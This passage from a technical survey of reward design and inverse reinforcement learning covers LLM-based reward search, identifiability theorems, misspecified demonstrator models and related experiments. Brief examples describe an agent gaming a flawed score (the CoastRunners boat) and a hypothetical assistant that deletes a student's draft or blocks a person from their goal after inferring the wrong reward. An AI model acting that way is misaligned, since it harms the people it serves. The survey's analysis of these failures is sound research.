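In each round the language model reviews the previous results and proposes modules to add, delete, modify or rewrite. MLREF trains agents on three variants of the pool. It discards variants that fall well below the best score so far and merges the modules of the rest. If all three fail, it goes back to the previous pool and tells the model what went wrong. The weights combine the model's judgement with the correlation, during training, between each module's reward and the agent's performance. The system also occasionally tries rarely used modules.

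Liu and colleagues compared three systems on 17 simulated robot tasks, giving each system the same language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and about 80 training runs per task. Locomotion scores are scaled so that 0 is the score of an agent trained on a sparse reward and 1 is the score of an agent trained on a human-written reward.

| System | Seven locomotion tasks (human-written reward = 1) | Ten manipulation tasks (raw score) |
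|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 2.14 | 0.664 |
| RF-Agent | 2.63 | 0.651 |
| MLREF | 3.29 | 0.708 |

On average, all three systems found rewards that clearly outperformed the human-written ones on the locomotion tasks. The averages are weaker evidence of which system is best. RF-Agent beat Eureka on only two of the seven locomotion tasks but still has the higher average, probably because its raw score on the cabinet-opening task was 0.70 and Eureka's was 0.40. MLREF scored 0.997 on that task. MLREF had the best result on four of the seven locomotion tasks but only two of the ten manipulation tasks.

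The choice of language model made a large difference. On three of the tasks, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o reduced MLREF's performance to 41 per cent of its original level on average, while removing the module pool reduced it to 73 per cent. Better models may therefore account for much of the improvement since 2023.

### What a person still has to supply

| Method | What the search adjusts | What a person supplies besides the score |
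|---|---|---|
| Enumeration (Singh and colleagues) | Values for a few features | The features and the values to try |
| Online gradient (Sorg and colleagues) | Parameters of the reward | A suitable planning agent |
| Two-level gradient (Zheng and colleagues, 2018) | A reward network | β, and a task in which the agent sometimes earns extrinsic reward |
| Lifetime rewards (Zheng and colleagues, 2020) | A reward network with memory | A family of related tasks to practise on |
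| Matching motivations (Wang and colleagues) | Weights on events | The list of events |
| Blended rewards (Gupta and colleagues) | The mix of primary reward and heuristic | The heuristic |
| Eureka and MLREF | Program code | A task description and the simulator's source code |

Some methods require much more. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) develops an approach in which an expert who already has the optimal policy and its value function designs rewards to help another agent learn faster. It also develops one in which the agent designs its own rewards as it learns, without an expert.

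Every search described here also needs a score. A score is often easier to write than a reward, because an agent doesn't have to learn from it directly. For enumeration, evolution and Eureka, the score is only used to compare agents that have finished training, so a count of the meals each agent ate in its lifetime is enough. But any mistake in the score carries over to the search. If someone searched for the reward that led to the highest game score in CoastRunners, they would probably find one that taught the boat to circle the lagoon even more efficiently.

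## Can behaviour reveal which reward produced it?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) doesn't need a score, because it gets its information about the task from a demonstrator. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that many different rewards fit the demonstrator's behaviour even in the best case, where the demonstrator acts exactly as the behavioural model predicts and we have watched long enough to know the probability of every action in every state. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because we could only learn these same probabilities from them.

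### The feasible set

The *feasible set* contains every reward function under which the model predicts exactly the observed behaviour. Suppose an optimal demonstrator always goes right in the corridor with cells A, B and Goal. The feasible set then includes the designer's reward of 10 for Goal and all its positive multiples and shaped versions. It also includes the reward of 0 for everything, because that reward makes every policy optimal.

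Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give a formula that covers the whole set for an optimal demonstrator:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V in the next state) − penalty(s, a)

Here V can be any function of the state, and it equals the value of each state under the resulting reward. The penalty is 0 for the actions the demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. With V(A) = 9, V(B) = 10 and penalties of 0.9 and 1.9 for going left from A and B, the formula gives the designer's reward. If V and the penalties are all 0, it gives the empty reward. If V is 0 and both penalties are 1, the agent loses 1 whenever it presses the left button, and Goal is worth nothing.

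### What a noisy demonstrator adds

An optimal demonstrator never shows how bad the other actions are. One who sometimes goes left does, because the worse an action is, the less often the demonstrator takes it. The clearest case is the maximum-entropy demonstrator, who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Let η be the rationality parameter, and let

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V in the next state)

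where V(s) is now the softened value, (1/η) ln Σ exp(η Q(s, a)). The demonstrator takes each action with probability

π(a|s) = exp(η Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(η Q(s, a′)) = exp(η [Q(s, a) − V(s)])

Taking logarithms, substituting for Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = (1/η) ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V in the next state)

The demonstrations determine the first term but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of V, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has V as its value function. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves one free number per state, which matches the freedom to choose V. The terms in V are potential shaping with Φ = −V, so for rewards of this form, potential shaping accounts for all the ambiguity.

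Suppose η is 1 and the demonstrator goes right 80 per cent of the time in both cells of the corridor. The value at Goal is 0 because the run ends there. Two of the rewards that fit are:

| Step | Reward if V(A) = V(B) = 0 | Reward if V(A) = 9 and V(B) = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Right from A | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Left from A, into the wall | −1.61 | −0.71 |
| Right from B, into Goal | −0.22 | 9.78 |
| Left from B | −1.61 | 0.29 |

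The first reward describes a demonstrator who prefers the right button wherever it is, and the second describes one who wants to reach Goal, but both predict the same 80 per cent in the same cells.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(η Q), where Q is the ordinary optimal action value, leaves nearly the same gap. In Lazzati and Metelli's formula, the only difference is that each action's probability is first divided by that of the most likely action in the state.

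*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis to rewards that also depend on where a step ends up. When outcomes are random, this adds a second way for rewards to differ without changing behaviour. If an action leads to two places with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both has the same average as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, so the demonstrator behaves the same way under either.

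| Demonstrator | What behaviour determines | What stays free, apart from shifting reward between random outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Which actions are best | The value of each state, and how much worse the other actions are |
| Boltzmann-rational, η known | How much worse each action is than the best one | The value of each state |
| Maximum-entropy, η known | The same gaps, measured in softened values | The softened value of each state |

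The first row applies to a demonstrator who takes each of the actions tied for best at least some of the time. Skalse and Abate show that if the demonstrator breaks ties in some other way, behaviour does not even reveal the full set of optimal actions. This is why the feasible set above includes the reward of 0.

### When the ambiguity matters

Not knowing which reward is the true one does no harm if the agent repeats the task in the same environment. Skalse and Abate prove that for both kinds of noisy demonstrator, all rewards in the feasible set rank all policies in the same order, as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same. If the demonstrator is optimal, the rewards have the same best policies but usually rank the others differently, which matters if something such as a closed road stops the agent from following the best one.

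Both rewards explained every demonstration, but they lead to different behaviour if the buttons in the corridor are swapped, so that the right button moves the agent left. An agent trained on the reward of 10 for reaching Goal presses left twice to get there. An agent trained on the reward that gives −1 for pressing left and 0 for pressing right stays in A, pressing right into the wall forever. This is optimal under its reward, because the return is 0, compared with −1.9 for walking to Goal.

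Skalse and Abate prove that a less drastic change is enough. They use a distance from 0 to 1 to measure how differently two rewards rank policies. If the transitions differ from the original ones in even one state, the feasible set contains rewards at distance 1 from each other in the new environment, whatever the demonstrator did in the old one. They illustrate this with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right ends up to the right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these outcomes, while another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1. If leftward moves have the same values with the signs reversed, the two rewards are indistinguishable on this grid. If the grid is not slippery and the agent always moves straight, it goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

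Changing the discount factor causes the same problem. If we shape the corridor's reward with Φ(B) = 1,000, using γ = 0.9, entering B adds 900 to the reward and leaving B subtracts 1,000. These cancel after discounting at γ = 0.9, but an agent with γ = 0.95 loses 50 by passing through B, so it stays in A.

These theorems cover every possible reward, including contrived ones. An algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards would reject a potential of 1,000, but a preference for simplicity can't distinguish "pressing right is good" from "Goal is good", because they are equally simple.

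### Rewards that depend only on the state

One reply is to let the reward depend only on the agent's state, not on which button it presses. This rules out most potential shaping. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which depends on s alone only if every state the agent can reach from s in one step has the same potential. In the corridor, A leads to A or B, so A and B must have equal potentials. B leads to A or Goal, so Goal must have the same potential too. The potential is therefore constant, and shaping can only add the same number to every reward.

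Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) prove a general version for maximum-entropy demonstrators in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It requires that chains of such comparisons connect all the states. A ring of four cells does not meet this condition if the agent must move at every step. Each move takes the agent from an odd cell to an even one or back, so the two groups can have different potentials without affecting behaviour.

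Fu and colleagues built this idea into adversarial IRL. Like generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the method trains a discriminator, but the score now has a fixed form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π is the agent's policy and f is a learned function. When the agent matches the demonstrator, D is 0.5 everywhere, so f equals ln π(a|s). Without further restrictions, that is the reward for pressing the usual buttons. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks:

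f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network h learns the shaping, and g is the reward to keep. They prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the environment is deterministic and passes the test above, and if the true reward, like g, depends only on the state.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" reports a test of transfer on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". After inferring a reward from demonstrations of running, the researchers shrank and disabled two of the ant's legs, then trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The ant turned to face forward and crawled on its two working legs, scoring 130.3 on average. A policy that GAIL had learned on the intact ant scored −58.8 when copied to the disabled one. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the inferred reward preserved the direction of travel but yielded only about 41% of that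 score. In a small maze where the researchers moved the walls, only the state-only version of adversarial IRL consistently found the goal.

The restriction lowers performance when the demonstrator cares about actions, for example because some take more effort. On a simulated running robot in an unchanged environment, state-only adversarial IRL scored 892, against 1,840 for a version whose reward could also depend on actions. A state-only reward also gives less protection when the demonstrator is optimal, since such a demonstrator never reveals the size of the gaps. For example, the reward that Ng and Russell's margin method found for the corridor depends only on position but assigns nothing to Goal.

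### Taking the average of the feasible set

When there is no further data and no such restriction, Lazzati and Metelli choose the policy with the highest average return across the feasible set of rewards. Picking any member of the set is optimistic, while preparing for the worst member is cautious and can take too much computation. Because a policy's return is linear in the reward, its average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward, so the agent can train on the average reward.

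The feasible set has no bounds, so its average depends on the limits one places on it. The usual choice is to limit every reward to between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some demonstrator policies over others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They instead limit the values of states and the gaps between actions in a way that favours no policy. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, the free function V is then as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to 0 and the average r(s, a) is ln π(a|s), up to scale. In the states an optimal demonstrator visited, the average is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for any other action.

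This is again the reward for pressing the usual buttons. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a 10 by 10 grid in which the demonstrator moved right for a few steps and stopped. They then reversed the arrow keys, and the trained agent tried to replay the demonstrator's key presses. They note that Fu and colleagues had considered the same logarithmic reward and found that it could fail in new environments. Averaging is a reasonable way to act when the true reward is unknown, but it can't determine whether the demonstrator cared about the button or the destination.

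### Watching the demonstrator somewhere else

The direct test is to swap the buttons and watch the demonstrator again. A demonstrator who wants to reach Goal will now press left, while one who likes the right button will keep pressing it.

Cao and colleagues turned this into a theorem for maximum-entropy demonstrators. Each environment gives one equation for every combination of state and action:

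r(s, a) = (1/η) ln π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ × (expected V₁ in the next state)

r(s, a) = (1/η) ln π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ × (expected V₂ in the next state)

The reward is the same in both environments, so subtracting one environment's equations from the other's leaves linear equations in V₁ and V₂ alone. If the two environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. In the corridor there are eight equations, four for each arrangement of the buttons. The eight unknowns are the four rewards and the values of A and B under each arrangement. With γ = 0.9 the solution is unique, without even a free constant, because the value at Goal is known to be 0.

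The environments can also differ only in the discount factor, as when a patient and an impatient person do the same task. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for when this difference is enough to identify the reward.

A deadline can also help distinguish between rewards within one environment. With one step left in A, a demonstrator who wants only to reach Goal can't get there, so goes left as often as right, while one who likes the right button still prefers it. Cao and colleagues prove that watching runs with a deadline of d + 1 steps or more determines the reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic and the demonstrator can stay put at the start and reach every state within d steps. The proof also assumes that the reward doesn't change as the deadline approaches and that the observer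 knows what the final state is worth.

All these results assume exact action probabilities. Probabilities estimated from real data contain errors, and Cao and colleagues point out that the equations can magnify them. Two nearly identical environments may satisfy the theorem and still give a useless estimate of the reward.

### Choosing which environments to use

Demonstrations take a skilled person's time, so it makes sense to collect them where they reveal most about the reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm choose from a fixed list of environments that share a reward but differ in their transitions or starting states. In each round, it picks an environment, receives one or more demonstrations there, and fits a single reward to all the demonstrations collected so far.

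The algorithm picks the environment whose demonstrations would add the most information about the reward's weights, relative to the information it already has. Demonstrations carry a lot of information about a weight if a small change in it would change the demonstrator's behaviour a lot, and none if the change would not affect behaviour, as with potential shaping. Suppose the algorithm has 20 units of information about one weight and 1 unit about another. An environment that would add 5 units about the first has a ratio of 0.25, and one that would add 2 units about the second has a ratio of 2, so the algorithm picks the second environment. With many weights, it makes the same comparison for combinations of them.

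Because the calculation relies on the current reward estimate, the algorithm begins with a warm-up in which it cycles through all the environments. Villin and colleagues then prove that, ignoring logarithms, the worst loss of return in any listed environment is at most proportional to

(d⋆ × d_U) / (n × m)

for n rounds of m demonstrations each. Here d_U is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the environments can reveal between them, and d⋆ is a related number that allows for noise. Twice as many demonstrations roughly halve the bound. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate, whereas the corresponding bound for cycling throughout grows with it. In an environment outside the list, there may be a further loss that no number of demonstrations removes, from aspects of the reward that no listed environment reveals.

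The proof assumes a finite number of states, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and a maximum-entropy demonstrator with a known η. It also requires the warm-up to use at most half the rounds. If the demonstrator does not follow this model, the bound grows in proportion to how far the demonstrator's behaviour falls short of optimal.

The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a test with 100 random mazes, each with 49 cells and three goals of unknown worth. When it chose mazes actively from the first round, with no warm-up, the algorithm needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. The theorem does not cover this version. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The algorithm often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In these the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among ordinary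 cells.

Villin and colleagues also generated small random environments and tested the inferred rewards in 1,000 unseen environments. Each method had 100 demonstrations, drawn from a list of ten environments. The table gives the worst loss of return, multiplied by 100.

| Where the demonstrations came from | List with even differences | List with uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
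| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Every environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, inferring a reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, copying the actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments differed from one another by similar amounts, nearly all the benefit came from variety, and choosing them carefully added little. Careful choice mattered more when some environments were near-duplicates and others were distinct. The last two rows weaken the argument that rewards transfer better than policies, because with demonstrations from only one environment, the inferred reward did worse than simply copying the demonstrator's actions.

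All the demonstrators in these experiments were programs, and the walls of a simulated maze are easy to rearrange. Villin and colleagues suggest that a robotics laboratory could easily vary the position, weight or friction of the objects a robot handles. The aspects of a reward that an environment can reveal depend on the environment's transitions, not on the reward. Before anyone gives a demonstration, an engineer with a good model of the robot could therefore calculate which aspects these changes can reveal, which would partly settle whether they reveal enough.

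Answering the rest would take an experiment in which people demonstrate a task on a real robot under several such changes. Researchers would then train agents for other physical changes, chosen in advance and left out of the demonstrations. Practical variety would be enough for that kind of task if a reward inferred from the varied demonstrations gave results close to those of training on a known task score, and clearly better than those of copying or of a reward inferred from the same number of demonstrations in one setting. If the results levelled off well short of the known score however many demonstrations the operators gave, either the available changes would be too alike or the operators would not be following the assumed model. To tell which, researchers could repeat the experiment under the same changes with simulated demonstrators, which follow the model exactly.

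## What happens when the model of the demonstrator is wrong?

The theorems about ambiguity assume that demonstrators follow a known rule, such as choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Real people don't follow any such rule exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) cites work by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard rules. A driver may take the slow road because they like the view, or because they misjudged the traffic, have driven that way for years, or have never heard of the fast road. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that explains the choice, so it tends to attribute the effects of any cause missing from the behavioural model to the reward.

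Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway after losing sleep over it. A model that treats the student's errors only as random noise does not distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none, because an analyst who assumes that the student overvalues the short term might infer that they enjoy long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues would not want an AI system to act on that inference by deleting the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

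### One behaviour, opposite rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, an observer cannot work out both what people want and what mistakes they make from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

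Take the corridor with cells A, B and Goal, and a demonstrator who always walks to Goal. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: seeks the highest return | 10 for Goal | Walks to Goal |
| Anti-rational: seeks the lowest return | −10 for Goal | Walks to Goal |
| Indifferent: walks to Goal whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Walks to Goal |

Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces the observed policy. Watching the demonstrator in more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity. Swapping the buttons can separate a demonstrator who wants Goal from one who likes the right button, but a rational demonstrator who wants Goal and an anti-rational one who hates it will both press left after the swap. An assistant that picked the wrong one of these last two explanations might try to keep the person away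 from Goal.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some degenerate pairs of planner and reward are among the simplest that fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits the behaviour produces the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The indifferent planner with a reward of 0 adds only a line or two to that program, so it is among the simplest pairs. So is a short-sighted planner that maximises its immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

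The pair that most people would consider right is probably longer, because it has to separate people's wants from their errors in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that the right pair is longer, but they label this a conjecture because they have not proved it. The argument about the anti-rational pair does not depend on this conjecture. Turning (p, R) into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two pairs are about equally simple however complicated people are.

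Complexity depends on the programming language. A language could give the right pair a one-character name, but its designer would already need to know which pair is right. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which basic operations, such as negating a reward or running a planner, can be written as short programs. They also argue that counting the program's running time makes no difference.

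The theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner beyond simplicity. The modest assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the anti-rational pair. It also rules out the indifferent pair, since nobody can do better than chance when the reward is always 0. It doesn't rule out a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, under which every mistake is deliberate. That takes another assumption, such as that people care about outcomes rather than their own movements. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and say that no amount of observation can supply them. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and someone has to decide how far to trust it. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless, because people routinely judge one another's preferences and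 mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that researchers could try to write down.

Examining the demonstrator's computation might also help. Suppose Alice holds a strong poker hand, Bob bets as though his is stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. She calls in both cases, but the computation differs, and someone who could read her algorithm might be able to tell which goal she had. They would still have to know what each variable represented, which is hard in a program and harder in a brain.

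The alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He calls the task of finding any reasonable approximation to what the person wants the "easy goal inference problem", and considers it wide open even under these conditions. Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only enables an agent to imitate that person. To do better, the agent must know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of errors "the main affair". He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. Route choice in Google Maps is one of these tasks, unlike designing a city.

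### When the amount of noise is wrong

Most applied work assumes a noisy but roughly rational demonstrator, and errors under this assumption can be much milder. As in the two-route example, if someone picks one of two options 80 per cent of the time, we can infer only that the product of the rationality parameter η and the gap in reward is 1.39. The gap is 1.39 if η is 1 and 0.69 if η is 2. An analyst who uses the same wrong η for every choice gets every reward wrong by the same factor, so an agent trained on the result still ranks all policies correctly.

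Problems arise when η varies. For example, a driver might choose carefully in the morning and carelessly after work, while the analyst assumes that η is always 1.

| | Morning: save ten minutes or not | Evening: avoid a toll or not |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's actual η | 2 | 0.5 |
| How often the driver picks the better option | 80% | 67% |
| True gap in reward | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Gap the analyst infers | 1.39 | 0.69 |

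The analyst correctly concludes that the driver likes saving time and dislikes tolls, but gets their relative importance backwards. An agent trained on the inferred reward would pay to take a toll road that saves ten minutes, even though the driver, thinking clearly, would not.

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors of this kind each standard model tolerates, given unlimited data and an unchanged environment.

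| Model the analyst assumes | Demonstrators for whom the inferred reward has the right optimal policies | Demonstrators for whom it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only those who fit the model exactly and use every optimal action | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Anyone who takes the best actions most often | Boltzmann-rational ones, with any η that stays the same in every state |
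| Maximum-entropy | No simple description | Maximum-entropy ones, with any η that stays the same in every state |

The driver meets the middle row's condition for optimal policies but not its condition for ranking. The Boltzmann model is therefore fairly robust to errors about the demonstrator if the designer only wants the best behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose someone values one thing at 6 and another at 10, but would have to wait two steps for the second. With γ = 0.7, the delayed option is worth 0.49 × 10 = 4.9, so they take the 6. An analyst who knows about the 6 but assumes γ = 0.99 also needs the delayed option to be worth 4.9 after discounting, and so infers a reward of about 5. An agent trained on that reward would choose the 6 even if both were available at once. Skalse and Abate find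 this sensitivity surprising, since researchers usually pick γ somewhat arbitrarily and it is hard to determine afterwards which value a demonstrator used.

There may be no single correct discount factor γ for people. Most people offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days choose the $110. A month later, some of them take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. No single γ produces that reversal. Behavioural scientists model it with hyperbolic discounting, which is steep over short delays and shallow over long ones. Skalse and Abate note that most IRL research still assumes a fixed γ.

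A wrong model of the transitions does similar damage, even if the demonstrator is the one who holds it. Suppose a bridge is jammed one day in ten, and a jam adds 30 minutes. A driver who thinks it is jammed every other day expects an average delay of 15 minutes, so she takes a detour that adds 10. An analyst who knows the true odds, and assumes the driver does too, calculates an average delay of 3 minutes and concludes that she dislikes the bridge itself by the equivalent of at least 7 minutes. If the inferred dislike is more than 10 minutes, an agent trained on that reward would take the detour even when the bridge was certain to be clear.

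These results require exactly the right optimal policies. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate presume that a nearly correct γ gives nearly correct policies, but they leave the question open. They also note that knowing more about the reward can remove the problem. For example, if only one transition has any reward, γ does not affect which policies are optimal.

### Do small errors stay small?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The pessimistic theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. It shows that for any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model but causes an enormous error in the inferred reward. This demonstrator departs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in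 the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

Their optimistic theorem gives a limit on the error:

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL(real choices ‖ predicted choices)

Here the KL divergence compares the person's choices with the model's predictions under the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of a choice responds to the reward. For example, suppose the true reward gap between two options is 1.10, so the model predicts that the person will pick the better one 75 per cent of the time, but the person actually picks it 80 per cent of the time. The analyst then infers a gap of 1.39, which gives a squared error of 0.083. The divergence is 0.007, and c is 0.16 if no gap can exceed 1.39, so the theorem's limit on the squared error is 0.088. This limit is proportional to the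 divergence, so improving the model lowers it.

The theorem requires *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, making an option more rewarding must never make a person turn away from it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. They also tested the theory in gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with simulated biases such as short-sightedness and false beliefs about the controls. Small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. They found the same with a bias they derived from real people's demonstrations, which is the most direct evidence about humans in the dispute.

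Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach the opposite conclusion, that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which is rarely true, and leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. They also object to measuring error by the squared difference between rewards. They prefer their own measure, which scores from 0 to 1 how differently two rewards rank policies and ignores potential shaping and differences of scale.

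The two measures can give very different results. If someone goes right 50.1 per cent of the time, the inferred reward for going right, with η = 1, is 0.004 above that for going left. At 49.9 per cent it is 0.004 below. The squared difference between the two gaps is a negligible 0.00006, but the rewards rank the actions in opposite orders and are at distance 1 by Skalse and Abate's measure. The reversal is harmless if the person hardly cares which way they go. But someone who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly can also make nearly even choices, and training an agent on the wrong sign would then leave them much worse off. The two cases produce the same data and differ in η, which the analyst has assumed.

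An error in the discount factor has a similar worst case, because a large potential cancels only under the γ it was built with. With the corridor's potential of 1,000, an error of 0.01 in γ leaves a residual of 10, which equals the whole reward for Goal.

### Experiments with biased demonstrators

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated biased people by altering the equation that a rational planner solves. For example, changing the transition probabilities produces optimism or an illusion of control, and changing the discounting produces short-sightedness. The first test used 20 random environments, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 candidate rewards. An algorithm that was given the demonstrator's bias computed the exact probability of each candidate from up to 30 steps of behavior.

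For every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses, there was at least one strength at which the demonstrator revealed more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. A driving simulation shows why. A car must merge into traffic, and the driver has one of four rewards. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges similarly under all four, so the demonstrations reveal almost nothing about which reward the driver has. A driver who plans only three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if the reward gives enough weight to speed, and merges otherwise. On average, watching this driver was about as informative as narrowing the four candidate rewards to two. Agents trained on rewards inferred by a second method earned 94 per cent of the possible return when the demonstrations came from the three-step driver and 86 per cent when they came from the seven-step driver.

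This works only if the algorithm accounts for the bias. When it treated biased demonstrators as noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. But assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength was in many cases still much better than assuming noisy rationality.

But someone still has to know the type of bias. Shah and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could learn the bias from data instead. They simulated demonstrators on 14 by 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The demonstrators were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or subject to one of two forms of hyperbolic discounting, and each type also had a version that chose partly at random. A neural network modeled how the demonstrator planned. In one method, the network learned from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and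 was then used to infer the rewards behind 1,000 others. In another method, which had no known rewards, the network first learned to imitate an optimal planner, and the algorithm then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together.

The table gives the return from acting optimally on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the six demonstrators in each column.

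| Method | Without random noise | With random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 87 | 47 |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 75 | 85 |
| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Network that learns planner and rewards together | 87 | 86 |
| Exact planner, near-optimality assumed | 96 | 48 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning a bias is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. The noise-free column supports this, since the exact planner scored highest there even though five of the six demonstrators violated its assumption. But with noisy demonstrators, it scored about half as much as the networks that learned. In these tests, a wrong assumption about noise lowered scores far more than a wrong assumption about bias.

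The experiment also reproduced the problem with opposite rewards. When Shah and colleagues skipped the step in which the network imitates an optimal planner, the return fell from an average of 86 per cent to about 3 per cent. Yet the network predicted the demonstrators better. On new grids with an optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly, compared with 64 per cent when the step was included. The model that predicted behaviour more accurately was nearly useless for inferring what the demonstrator wanted, much as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

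### Adding the missing information

Because behaviour alone is not enough to infer rewards, recent methods add various kinds of information. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses known rewards, as Shah and colleagues did, but doesn't model the planner. Each training task includes some behaviour and the correct rewards for a sample of states. One network condenses the behaviour into a summary, and another predicts a state's reward from the summary and the state. Because the behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt at the task, the method could in principle learn from someone who merely points at a cup.

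Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the predictions become as good as the behaviour allows. If people reach towards a shelf equally often for a cup and for a plate, the network will give each object half the reward. The method scored close to the maximum on the benchmark of Shah and colleagues, and also worked on simulated robot tasks with very poor demonstrations. It needs people to behave the same way after training as during it, and somebody to know the true rewards for the training tasks. That is feasible when an experimenter tells people to put a block in a tray, but nobody has such labels for what people want from their careers.

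*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes weaker assumptions. Its algorithm needs several demonstrators and, for each, an upper limit on how far their return falls short of the best possible. It keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Suppose three options have nonnegative rewards that add up to 1. Ann always picks the first and is at most 0.1 short of optimal, while Ben always picks the second and is at most 0.3 short. Rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 satisfy both limits. Rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 do not, because Ben would be 0.8 short.

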